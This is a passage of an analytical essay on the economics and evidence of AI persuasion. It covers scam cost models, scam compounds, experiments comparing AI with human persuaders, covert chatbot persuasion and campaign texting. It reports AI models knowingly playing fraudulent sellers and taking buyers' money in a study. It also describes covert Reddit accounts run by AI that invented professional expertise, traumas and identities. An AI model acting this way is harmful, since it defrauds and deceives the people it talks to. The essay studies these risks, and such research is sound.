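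An AI persuader with fixed weights lasts only in a limited sense. It has no information about events after its training unless somebody supplies it, and its manner and arguments may become dated. It has a record of its followers only if the operator keeps one. Somebody must also pay for the computers, repair them and keep them running. If the operator lost interest, ran out of money or died without an heir, the campaign would end, as a young sect can when its founder dies, unless someone else with a copy of the model continued it.

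## Fraud, where the persuader's time is the main cost

An AI persuader runs only while somebody pays for it, and fraud can cover its own costs. Fraud is also a better test of the value of a persuader's time than elections are. In a romance or investment scam, a criminal talks privately with a victim, often for weeks or months, and gets either a sum of money or nothing. The scam mainly takes the time of whoever does the talking. If a lack of time has ever limited persuaders, it should have limited them in these scams.

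### Which strangers are worth the time

The best-known account of this cost is Cormac Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012). Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, starts from the fact that most strangers will never pay. A scammer cannot tell in advance who will, so he spends time on people who won't and overlooks some who would have. His return on a campaign is

Return = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

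N is the number of people the fraudster contacts, and d is the share of them he could defraud. He pursues a share t of these good prospects and a share f of the bad ones. G is his gain from each victim, and C is what he spends on staff time for each bad prospect.

Suppose that one person in 1,000 would fall for a fraud (d), each victim yields $2,000 (G) and pursuing each person costs the fraudster $20 (C). If he contacts a million people and pursues them all, he takes $2 million from 1,000 victims and spends almost $20 million on everyone else, so he has to be selective about whom he pursues.

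Early replies give him some clues, and he decides how promising a person must look before he goes on. As he relaxes this standard, t and f both rise. The most promising people come first, so t rises quickly compared with f at the start and slowly later. A graph of t against f is therefore a curve that starts steep and flattens out. Each small step along it adds N × d × G × dt to his income and N × (1 − d) × C × df to his costs, where dt and df are the small increases in t and f. He should stop where the two are equal, which is where the slope of the curve is

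dt/df = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

With the numbers above, the slope is about 10, so he should stop when one more percentage point of the bad prospects brings him ten more points of the good ones. If C falls to $0.20, the slope is about 0.1, and he should continue until one more point of the bad prospects brings only a tenth of a point of the good ones.

How many people the scammer then pursues depends on how good his clues are. The table below assumes weak clues. He gives everyone a score, the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and good prospects score one standard deviation higher on average.

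| A million contacts, 1,000 of them good prospects | C = $20 | C = $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good prospects pursued | 3.6% | 99.7% |
| Share of bad prospects pursued | 0.25% | 96% |
| Victims | 36 | 997 |
| Spending on bad prospects | $51,000 | $193,000 |
| Profit | $21,000 | $1.8 million |

The scammer in the right-hand column finds 28 times as many victims because each wasted conversation costs him a hundredth as much, so he can pursue people who are less likely to fall for the scam. He has so many more of these conversations that he spends more on them in total. He is no more persuasive than the other scammer and has no better clues about whom to target.

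### Who becomes a target

The same reasoning applies to a single person. A scammer profits on average from pursuing someone with a chance p of paying when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × C. If the gain G is $2,000 and the cost C is $20, the person's chance of paying must be at least about one in 100, but if the cost is $0.20, one in 10,000 is enough.

Cheaper conversations also expose people with little money to fraud. If a conversation costs $20, a person with a 1 in 100 chance of paying is worth pursuing only if the scammer can take about $2,000 from them. If it costs $0.20, about $20 is enough.

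Herley uses the model to explain why so many scam emails tell absurd stories about West African riches. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes time. A ridiculous story puts off everyone except the most gullible, who are the only people worth answering. A scammer whose conversations take little of his time has much less need to put anyone off. He can tell a believable story and patiently address the doubts of people who reply.

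Scam organisations already sort people this way. In interviews for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), insiders from compounds in Southeast Asia described dropping people who had limited means, seldom replied or kept expressing doubts. Being poor, unresponsive or sceptical has therefore protected people partly because they weren't worth a worker's time. That protection weakens as automation reduces the labour each scam needs, so the victims of automated fraud may differ from past victims.

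Herley's model also covers cases where good prospects are rare. If their density falls tenfold, the number of victims found can fall a thousandfold, because the scammer has fewer people to find and must also be far pickier. He needs to find many victims to learn how to recognize them, but he can't find them profitably until he can recognize them. Cheap conversation offers a way out, because he can afford the early mistakes.

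The model leaves out competition, though. It treats d and G as fixed, but ten thousand scammers who could hold conversations cheaply would be chasing the same people's savings. Many people might stop answering strangers altogether.

### Buying time with forced labour

Long before criminals had language models, they got around the shortage of hours by recruiting people with false job offers, locking them in compounds and making them send messages. UN News (2026) reports credible estimates of at least 300,000 people working in scam operations across Southeast Asia, with victims trafficked from 66 countries. About three-quarters of the compounds are in the Mekong region. Some sources put the industry's annual worldwide revenue at around $64 billion. The United Nations' *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026) says the UN human rights office behind these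 figures also documented torture, sexual abuse, forced abortions and the withholding of food.

Gressel and colleagues examined how the work is divided. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders, mostly trafficking survivors but also managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff only made contact and built trust. They then had to hand promising victims to senior staff, who took the money.

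The syndicates would hardly house, guard and discipline so many workers if the only shortage were of willing victims. In these scams, another worker with a phone evidently brings in more money than the worker costs, whereas further speeches in Hitler's campaigns brought few extra votes. Fraud is therefore the clearest case in which a persuader's time limited the results.

Human persuaders in the compounds had already loosened that limit. Text messages can wait a few minutes for an answer, so one worker can keep dozens of conversations going, and a syndicate can run many workers. A syndicate that stopped using human workers would also avoid the raids, bribes, escapes and informers that come with a building full of captives. These problems are a harsher form of the delegation problem that leaders of secret groups face.

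### Language models against human operators

By 2024, language models had matched skilled people at one early step of fraud, getting the target to click a link. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), researchers sent deceptive emails to 101 recruits who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing. Emails written by human experts got 54 per cent of recipients to click, as did emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. Ordinary scam emails got 12 per cent. Each group had only about 25 people, and someone who clicks a link may never go on to send money.

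The AI was no more skilled than the experts in that experiment, yet Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could raise profits by up to 50 times with large audiences, provided the attacker recovers the cost of building the system. The gain comes from cheaper labour, as in the table above.

Long scams depend on trust, which Gressel and colleagues tested in a week-long trial. Their 22 participants each texted two partners every day, believing both were human. One was a member of university staff, and the other was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. On average, participants trusted the AI partner more, and one called it "a very good listener". Participants sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages.

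On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. In this small group, the AI succeeded with ten people (46 per cent) and the human partner with four (18 per cent). The partners also recommended different kinds of app, which may explain part of the gap.

The trial is good evidence that a model could do the slow, friendly work that occupies 87 per cent of the staff in that division at least as well as briefly trained people. It does not show that AI beats professionals, because the human partners had six hours of training and none of a real scammer's experience. Participants had also agreed to chat with both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, which removed the hardest part of a scam, getting a stranger to keep replying. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending one's savings.

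The compounds had not handed that work over to AI when Gressel and colleagues finished their interviews. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate and polish messages or draft replies. The researchers heard of no scam that AI ran from start to finish, and insiders named cost as the main obstacle, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. AI would therefore have to become cheaper than forced labour before it lowered Herley's C. Insiders also said the final stage, when the money changes hands, was too important to give to anyone but their most skilled people.

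Using AI to run short scam conversations already costs very little. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, asked ten current models to play the seller in a common small fraud, in which a buyer pays a delivery fee for goods that never arrive. Other copies of the same model played the buyers. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations. The experiment cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents a conversation. The fee was $70, so a seller with real customers could cover that cost if about one conversation in 4,700 ended in full payment.

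Squire measured whether models are willing to commit fraud, so the success rate is weak evidence of how human buyers would respond. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, though their effects on the buyer differed greatly. xAI's Grok refused all 120 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus usually played the seller but agreed that the buyer didn't have to pay until delivery, which made the fraud impossible. Moonshot's Kimi took the money in 99 of its 120 conversations. In 133 conversations across all the models, the seller recognised the scam and took the money anyway.

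Refusals protect buyers only if every capable model refuses, because a criminal can switch to another model when one refuses. A syndicate that relies on human workers has to threaten each one who objects.

### What the loss figures show

Reported fraud losses have risen quickly. The US Federal Trade Commission received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, including $7.9 billion from investment scams. The FBI separately counted $20.9 billion in internet crime losses, up from $16.6 billion in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*.

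British figures distinguish between authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick victims into making a payment themselves, and unauthorised fraud, in which criminals make the payment without permission, mostly with stolen card details. Authorised losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025 to £576.4 million, while unauthorised losses fell by 5 per cent, according to Payment Expert (2026). In the first half of 2026, authorised losses rose by 22 per cent on a year earlier to £316 million and unauthorised losses fell by 2 per cent, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

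This could be because persuasion is taking less of scammers' time, or because better card security has pushed criminals towards tricking people, with or without AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, says AI has created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals. That is a judgement by people who see many cases, but it does not include an estimate of how much of the rise is due to AI.

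The growth in reported American fraud losses began too early for AI to explain all of it. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* gives a rise of 558 per cent over five years, to $12.5 billion in 2024. ChatGPT did not exist for the first half of that period.

The FBI's first count of complaints that mentioned AI found losses of $893 million for 2025, about 4 per cent of all reported losses. The true share could be much larger, since victims who didn't know that a machine had written to them could not report it. Fraud investigators still describe AI mostly as a tool for human workers. In August 2026 Eric Huber of TD Bank told a security conference that such software helps "some poor person do the scamming", according to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026).

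The average reported loss rose from about $19,300 to $20,700 per complaint to the FBI and from about $4,800 to $5,300 per report to the FTC. It also rose for British investment fraud in 2025, when total losses grew by 40 per cent and cases by 26 per cent (UK Finance, 2026). If conversations that take scammers little time were already drawing in people with less to lose, the average should have fallen. The official figures therefore do not yet show the large increase in victims with small losses that Herley's model leads one to expect.

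Reported losses might not reveal a flood of small automated frauds, however. Police agencies believe that only 2 to 6.7 per cent of victims report their losses, and people who lose $20 are probably the least likely to do so. The FTC's highest estimate of the true American loss in 2024 was $195.9 billion, nearly 16 times the reported figure.

### What still stops the money

A scammer with unlimited time to talk still needs somewhere to receive the money. Many use mule accounts, which are bank accounts in other people's names used to move stolen funds. These take effort to obtain, and banks close the ones they find. Squire's figure of 1.5 cents a conversation doesn't include the cost of these accounts.

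*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a contest between scammers and AI decoys that pose as victims. In Herley's terms, a decoy is a bad prospect that looks like a good one. The decoys waste the scammer's time and try to learn where he wants the money sent, so that a bank can close the mule account. The paper treats these accounts as a limited supply that a scammer can use up.

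In the simulation, the scammer began to lose money on average once decoys made up somewhere between 55 and 60 per cent of his contacts. He remained just as good at defrauding the real people he reached, about half of whom paid at most decoy levels. As decoys became more common, he grew suspicious and broke off sooner, so the share of decoys that got his account details fell from 39 per cent, when they made up 5 per cent of his contacts, to under 4 per cent, when they made up 80 per cent.

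Satyam and colleagues present these thresholds as properties of their model, not forecasts. The model also charges the scammer 5 units for each turn of conversation with a decoy, against a gain of 100 from a victim. A scammer who paid a cent or two for a whole conversation would lose little from the wasted time, so the decoys would hurt him mainly by exposing his accounts.

Criminals can bypass banks by using cryptocurrency. It was involved in more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, some $11.4 billion, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). When victims do use a bank, it can't easily recognise a fraudulent payment, because the real customer is making it. British banks stopped £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, which the industry describes as 70p in every £1 attempted. That ratio leaves out the payments victims were tricked into making.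 Including them lowers it to about 57p, even if the £1.68 billion already counts the payments of this kind that banks stopped.

Banks that must repay victims have more reason to stop these payments. Banks in the United States mostly do not repay victims. Satyam and colleagues cite a Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks that own Zelle, a payment network, reimbursed victims of such scams only 12 per cent of the time in 2023.

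Software that scans messages for abuse does little against long scams. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented trust-building conversations through three widely used filters, from Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the filters correctly identified any of the conversations, because the messages were friendly, but Meta's flagged nearly all the invented tax scams, which relied on threats.

Warnings seem to help with some kinds of fraud. British losses to criminals posing as a bank or the police fell by 12 per cent in 2025, while losses to most other kinds of fraud that rely on persuasion rose. PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* reports that UK Finance partly credited education campaigns for a similar fall in the first half of that year. Bank and police impersonators tell much the same story to everyone, so a warning can describe it in advance, which is harder with a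 scam that adapts to each victim over several weeks.

Cheap conversations also make public caution less effective. Suppose warnings make people so wary that the scammer in the table has one good prospect in 10,000 contacts instead of one in 1,000. At $20 a conversation, his victims per million people fall from 36 to practically none, and he has to give up, but at $0.20 they fall from 997 to 69, and he still makes a profit.

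## What AI persuaders achieve in experiments and in the field

Researchers who study AI persuasion usually ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation and compare the answers. Most of these experiments measure only acceptance, the second step in Zaller's model, because the participants have already agreed to read what the AI writes. Fewer studies measure reception, but some recent field trials and the 2026 American midterm elections give a rough idea of how many people will talk to an AI persuader.

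### AI against champion debaters

AI persuaded people more than humans did in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, although the humans had ample opportunity to win. The four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how much further people moved than the control group did.

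The human persuaders included 132 members of the public and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The researchers also selected the best 87 of 1,154 entrants in a three-week tournament. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
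|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers also estimated the persuasive ability of 275 individuals from the public, the tournament and the debating circuit, and none scored higher than the AI. The best, a coached debater, scored four points lower. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

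The yardstick argument assumes that AI persuades no better than the best humans, which is no longer true in typed conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test salespeople or politicians, who might do better than debaters, or people whom the listener already knows and trusts.

### Speed is a human limit too

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To find out whether this explained the AI's lead, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims, but they became only one point more persuasive, which could be due to chance.

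The researchers also slowed the AI down by limiting its replies to roughly the debaters' length and making it wait an average of 92 seconds before each one. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

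Time therefore limits how much a human persuader can say in each conversation, as well as how many conversations they can have. A debater who writes 54 words in 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute. Someone who reads at an ordinary 240 words a minute finishes that reply in 14 seconds and then waits for the next one. The same reader needs more than a minute for the AI's 294 words. The AI already writes faster than the person reads, so a faster AI would gain little.

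A model would have this advantage even in a single conversation, so a developer could not remove it by limiting the number of copies. Short, slow replies did remove it in this experiment, but few companies would want to sell a chatbot that takes a minute and a half to reply.

A human organisation could also loosen this limit. The experiment's chat window did not allow pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while their partner was writing. A campaign office or a scam compound can keep prepared answers to the usual objections and paste them within seconds. AI's lead over a team with prepared answers is probably smaller than its lead over the human persuaders in the experiment.

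Speech may also narrow the gap. People talk at about 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters typed, and an AI that speaks aloud must keep to a pace the listener can follow. The preachers and demagogues of the past mostly spoke, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, so their results do not show that an AI would beat a gifted speaker in the same room.

The human persuaders often held several conversations back to back, and they were as persuasive in the later ones as in the earlier ones. Tiredness may still limit how many hours a person can work.

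The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied.

### What training adds, and what tailoring doesn't

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were much larger, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers mainly wanted to find out what makes an AI persuasive. They also found that a conversation shifted opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message.

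Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. How developers trained a model after that first stage mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably the same size, differed by more than three points. When the researchers trained a small, openly available model to persuade, it matched the older GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a persuader can get a leading company's results from the year before without using its best system.

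How persuasive the AI was also depended on its instructions. An AI told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions based on deep canvassing, the long and personal doorstep method that works for humans, worked less well than simply telling the AI to be persuasive.

Some models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and others were trained on details such as age, gender and party. This tailoring added an average of only 0.43 points, and no method added as much as one. The result bears on the claim that AI ends the old trade-off between reach and dialogue. An AI that can reply to each of a million people has an advantage over a pamphlet, but knowing who they are adds almost nothing to that advantage, at least in a single conversation about politics.

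Even the advantage of dialogue may come partly from its length. The written message was 200 words long, while a conversation of several turns contains far more text and more claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. A longer written message might have closed some of the gap if people had read all of it.

### How long a changed opinion lasts

Most of the change in people's views after a single conversation fades within weeks. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study kept 36 to 42 per cent of the change. Chen and colleagues found much the same with a different model and an American sample. Their chatbot added about 13 points to support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents, and roughly 5 of those points remained about five weeks later.

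In the experiments with human persuaders, the AI's effect was still 1.9 points after a median of ten months, down from 12.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

The effect fades fastest at the start. About 15 per cent remained after ten months, whereas nothing measurable would have remained if the effect had kept only 40 per cent of its strength each month. This comparison across studies is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts.

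Repeated conversations could make up for the loss. If each conversation added 12.9 points and 40 per cent of any change survived the month, a persuader who came back every month would eventually keep the person between about 9 and 22 points above where they started. This holds only if later conversations add as much as the first, which nobody has shown, and people may get bored of the subject.

### The price of a persuaded voter

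Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with an AI, against $100 with ordinary adverts. They calculated the AI figure by dividing the cost of getting one conversation by 0.05, the share of people whose opinion had still changed about a month later.

- An unpaid advert on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. With five cents each for running the AI, that is $3.68 a conversation and $74 a voter.
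- Paying people $1 to chat brought the cost down to $2.64 a conversation, or $53 a voter.
- Recruiting people through Prolific, a website whose users take surveys for money, cost $2.39 a conversation, or $48 a voter.
- Video adverts cost about $50 for every thousand viewers. The researchers assumed that an advert permanently persuades one viewer in 2,000, which makes $100 a voter.

The cheapest method, talking to people on Prolific, also has the smallest reach. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and win about 21,000 votes, even under the researchers' very pessimistic assumption about video.

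The "voter" in these figures is someone who changed their answer to a question about college fees, not their choice of candidate. In American field experiments, ordinary campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on candidate choice. But AI has moved candidate preferences in surveys held during real campaigns. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a chatbot shifted participants by about 10 points in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, more than in the United States.

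The price per voter persuaded also depends heavily on how close the election is. On the eve of an election, the 13-point effect would not yet have faded, so at $3.68 a conversation the price would be about $28. Ten months earlier, it would be about $190 if the effect faded as it did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

A sensible campaign would therefore save its conversations for the last few days, when it would help to hold many at once. A national advert like Chen and colleagues' would bring in about 1.1 million conversations. At ten minutes each, holding them all in the final week would take about 4,600 full-time canvassers. A party in a presidential election could find that many people, but most campaigns and nearly all lone individuals could not.

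### Where "73 of 8,000" comes from

Writers who doubt the danger of AI persuasion often point out that only 73 of 8,000 people would talk about politics with an AI. *Science* magazine repeated the figure in an August 2026 feature. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of that feature, takes it as proof that willingness to talk is the main bottleneck.

The figure comes from Chen and colleagues' advert with the $1 reward. It counts only people who sent the chatbot at least two messages, and another 29 sent one. Most of the 8,000 people shown the advert probably scrolled past without reading it, as people do with nearly all adverts, so they never considered whether to talk to an AI. A response of about 1 per cent is ordinary for online advertising.

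The figure is a fair guide to how many people will talk to a political chatbot that a stranger advertises to them, but a poor one to how many would discuss politics with a chatbot they already use. It also does not show that everyone else refused.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people use for their own purposes, which the adverts could not test. The field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

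The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. If the three groups were of similar size, about 1,000 people each, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations is hard to distinguish from no shift.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an argument they did not ask for. The result also counts against the idea that constant presence alone would persuade people. Eight weeks of access to the same person, which a stranger with a leaflet never gets, had about a tenth of the effect of one direct conversation.

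The covert approach looks stronger once audience size is counted. Under 1 per cent of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' advert held a real conversation. If each of them moved as far as Kalla's participants did, the average shift among everyone who saw the advert would be about 0.2 points. A covert shift of one point across every user would be five times as large, or a million changed answers among 100 million users. But only someone who controls a chatbot that people already rely on could do this, which rules out an outside propagandist.

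The subject probably mattered too, because the chatbot could try to persuade people only when economic policy came up, and most people don't often ask a chatbot about that. They do ask about their health, their money and their relationships. A chatbot meant to manipulate people on those subjects would have far more opportunities, but Kalla's experiment did not test how well it would use them.

The right kind of warning can reduce an AI's influence on political issues, even though open persuasion, where everyone could see what the AI was doing, worked so much better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British participants in July 2026. Some saw only a label saying that the chatbot was an AI. Others also saw its instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. People who had seen the instructions changed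 their minds less.

The order to hide the goal may explain part of this effect. Readers who learn that someone was told to conceal an attempt to change their minds have reason to distrust everything else that person writes, while learning only about the attempt would matter little.

### Texting voters in 2026

AI persuaders had a large audience of real voters in the November 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns whose chatbots could hold thousands of text conversations a day, recording what voters cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia, calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used a chatbot because it let his campaign hear from more people.

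Few voters wrote back. According to Tadepalli, one campaign told CBS News that 1.7 per cent of the voters it texted replied and that 10 to 20 per cent of those kept talking for an hour or more. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court race earlier in the year, a group supporting Chris Taylor had a chatbot text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that a little over 10,000 responded, which is about 0.9 per cent.

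NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) quotes higher figures from Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells the service and so has an interest in reporting high response rates. Santalucia says that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, but the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. The rates may differ because the company sends several texts to each person or counts only longer exchanges as conversations.

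The AI's capacity mattered little in these campaigns. If each of the 10,000 people in Wisconsin had taken ten minutes, about 42 volunteers could have answered them all in a 40-hour week. According to NPR, a human wrote the first message in almost every campaign, and the AI took over only when somebody replied. The campaigns were mainly paying for access to phone numbers, and many of the people they texted found the messages annoying.

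Some voters did stay on, however. If 1.7 per cent of a million people replied to a stranger's chatbot and 10 to 20 per cent of those talked to it for an hour or more, that would be 1,700 to 3,400 people. Some of them are probably testing it, and others already support the candidate. A group that size makes no difference in an election, but it is what a persuader looking for a few unusually receptive people would be trying to find.

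It is unclear whether any of this changed votes. Tadepalli points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on adverts made with AI, that Republicans did about 90 per cent of the spending, and that polls in key races then underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is a reasonable point against the idea that AI adverts swing elections, but it isn't much evidence about AI conversation, because adverts aren't conversations and polls miss for many reasons. In any case, AI would not need a large effect to match human-run campaigns. According to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*, political texts bring slightly more people to the polls, and it is easier to get supporters to vote than to get people to change sides.

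### Covert accounts and their audiences

Governments that run fake accounts have used language models since at least 2024, when OpenAI began to publish reports on operations that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations, linked to countries including Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. The scale runs from 1, for posts that stay in one community on one platform, to 6, for an operation that provokes a government response or a call to violence. None of the five scored above 2. Tadepalli adds that many of these operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, because nobody else was replying.

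The ratings cover only the operations that OpenAI caught, so they leave out any that reached real people unnoticed. They also date from 2024, when models were much weaker than those that beat the debaters. But the 2024 operations were weak because they lacked an audience, and an operation without an audience gains nothing from a better model.

In one experiment, covert AI accounts reached people who were willing to listen. Researchers secretly ran the accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Moderators and users found out and objected only after the experiment had ended. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the AI's comments. The accounts claimed professional expertise, described personal traumas and took on racial, religious or political identities to suit the argument.

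Analysing the comments shows which tactics the AI used, but not how many people changed their minds or for how long. It also suggests that an AI, unlike a single human persuader, can choose its biography. A preacher has one life story, which the audience can check, whereas an AI with a thousand accounts can claim to be a nurse in one conversation and a veteran in the next. Teams of human trolls have done the same, but more slowly.

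### Rare changes and real actions

An average effect of 12.9 points could mean that everyone moved about 13 points, or that one person in eight was completely converted and nobody else moved. These two outcomes have very different consequences for harm. Political scientists care mostly about the average because elections depend on it, but the yardstick argument depends on the rare person who changes completely.

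Experiments are too small to reliably find that person. Suppose again that one person in 100,000 would yield to a call to violence. The 2025 study, the largest of its kind, had 76,977 participants, and there is nearly an even chance that none of them would. No ethics committee would let researchers test for this, but even if they could and found nobody, the true rate might still be as high as one in 26,000, or 13,000 people among 336 million weekly users.

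Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but very large changes were more common when it argued against the theory. A later correction could also undo the increases in belief. These results are mildly reassuring about the extreme cases, although people who start out unsure are not the people one would worry about most.

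Actions are harder to study than opinions, and researchers have mostly tested small actions. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Participants who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, while those who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more.

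In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers wanted to promote a fifth of the catalogue but did not tell the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues count this study among the evidence that AI can influence what people buy. The stakes were again low, and the participants had come to choose a book anyway.

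An AI that changes people's opinions may not change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found no relationship between the two effects. In that research, conversations packed with information, the kind that works best for changing opinions, did less to get people to take political action. Costello and colleagues found a similar gap when participants drafted mock social media posts. An AI that had argued against a conspiracy theory changed their posts considerably, but one that had argued for it changed them little, even though it had strengthened their belief in the theory.

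If so, the gap between opinion and action protects people from AI persuasion in general, because changing what somebody thinks doesn't necessarily change what they do. The decay of persuasive effects over time protects them much less. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the donors a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on what they gave, but the charity kept the first donation. A person who has sent their savings to a swindler, or hurt somebody, may well think differently ten months later, but that doesn't undo the harm.

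## Close attention to many people at once

Getting someone to donate or change a survey answer after one conversation is a small effect. The most alarming reports about chatbots concern people who talked to one for weeks or months and ended up deluded, estranged from their families or dead. Opinion experiments have too few participants to find such people, but a chatbot with 800 million users that ruined the life of one in 10,000 would ruin 80,000 lives.

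Gurus, abusive partners and con artists have long done this kind of damage by giving someone close attention, but each could do it to only a few people at a time.

### How many people one person can know well

*Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* (Dunbar, 2025) describes a typical person's relationships as circles of about 5, 15, 50 and 150 people, each including the smaller ones. The smallest circle is made up of close friends and relatives. To stay in it, two people need to be in touch at least once a week. The circle of 15 takes contact once a month, and the circle of 150 once a year. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (Dunbar, 2020) reports that people give about 40 per cent of their social time to the closest five and another 20 per cent to the next ten.

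Becoming close to someone takes even more time. Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, surveyed 355 adults who had recently moved and followed 112 new students through their first weeks at university. He estimated that two people need 40 to 60 hours together to become casual friends and more than 200 to become close friends, according to the University of Kansas' *How to make friends?* (2018).

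If making a close friend takes about 200 hours, a persuader who talked for 14 hours a day could make about 25 in a year. That number would fall as existing friendships began to take time to maintain. Each day, a million instances of an AI model could provide 24 million hours of conversation, enough for 200 hours with each of 120,000 new people, if those people had the time.

Many researchers reject 150, the best-known of Dunbar's numbers. Dunbar first derived it by extending to humans the relationship between brain size and group size in other primates. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the analysis with larger datasets and several statistical methods. Their estimates of the average human group size ranged from 16 to 109 people, with margins of error spanning 2 to 520, and they concluded that naming any single number was futile.

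That criticism weakens the argument from brains more than the argument from time. Dunbar also relies on records of phone calls, Christmas cards and online messages, in which the average network has about 154 people. *Social Physics* (2026) treats the exact sizes of the circles as open to debate but the scarcity of time and attention as well established. The comparison between humans and AI depends only on that scarcity.

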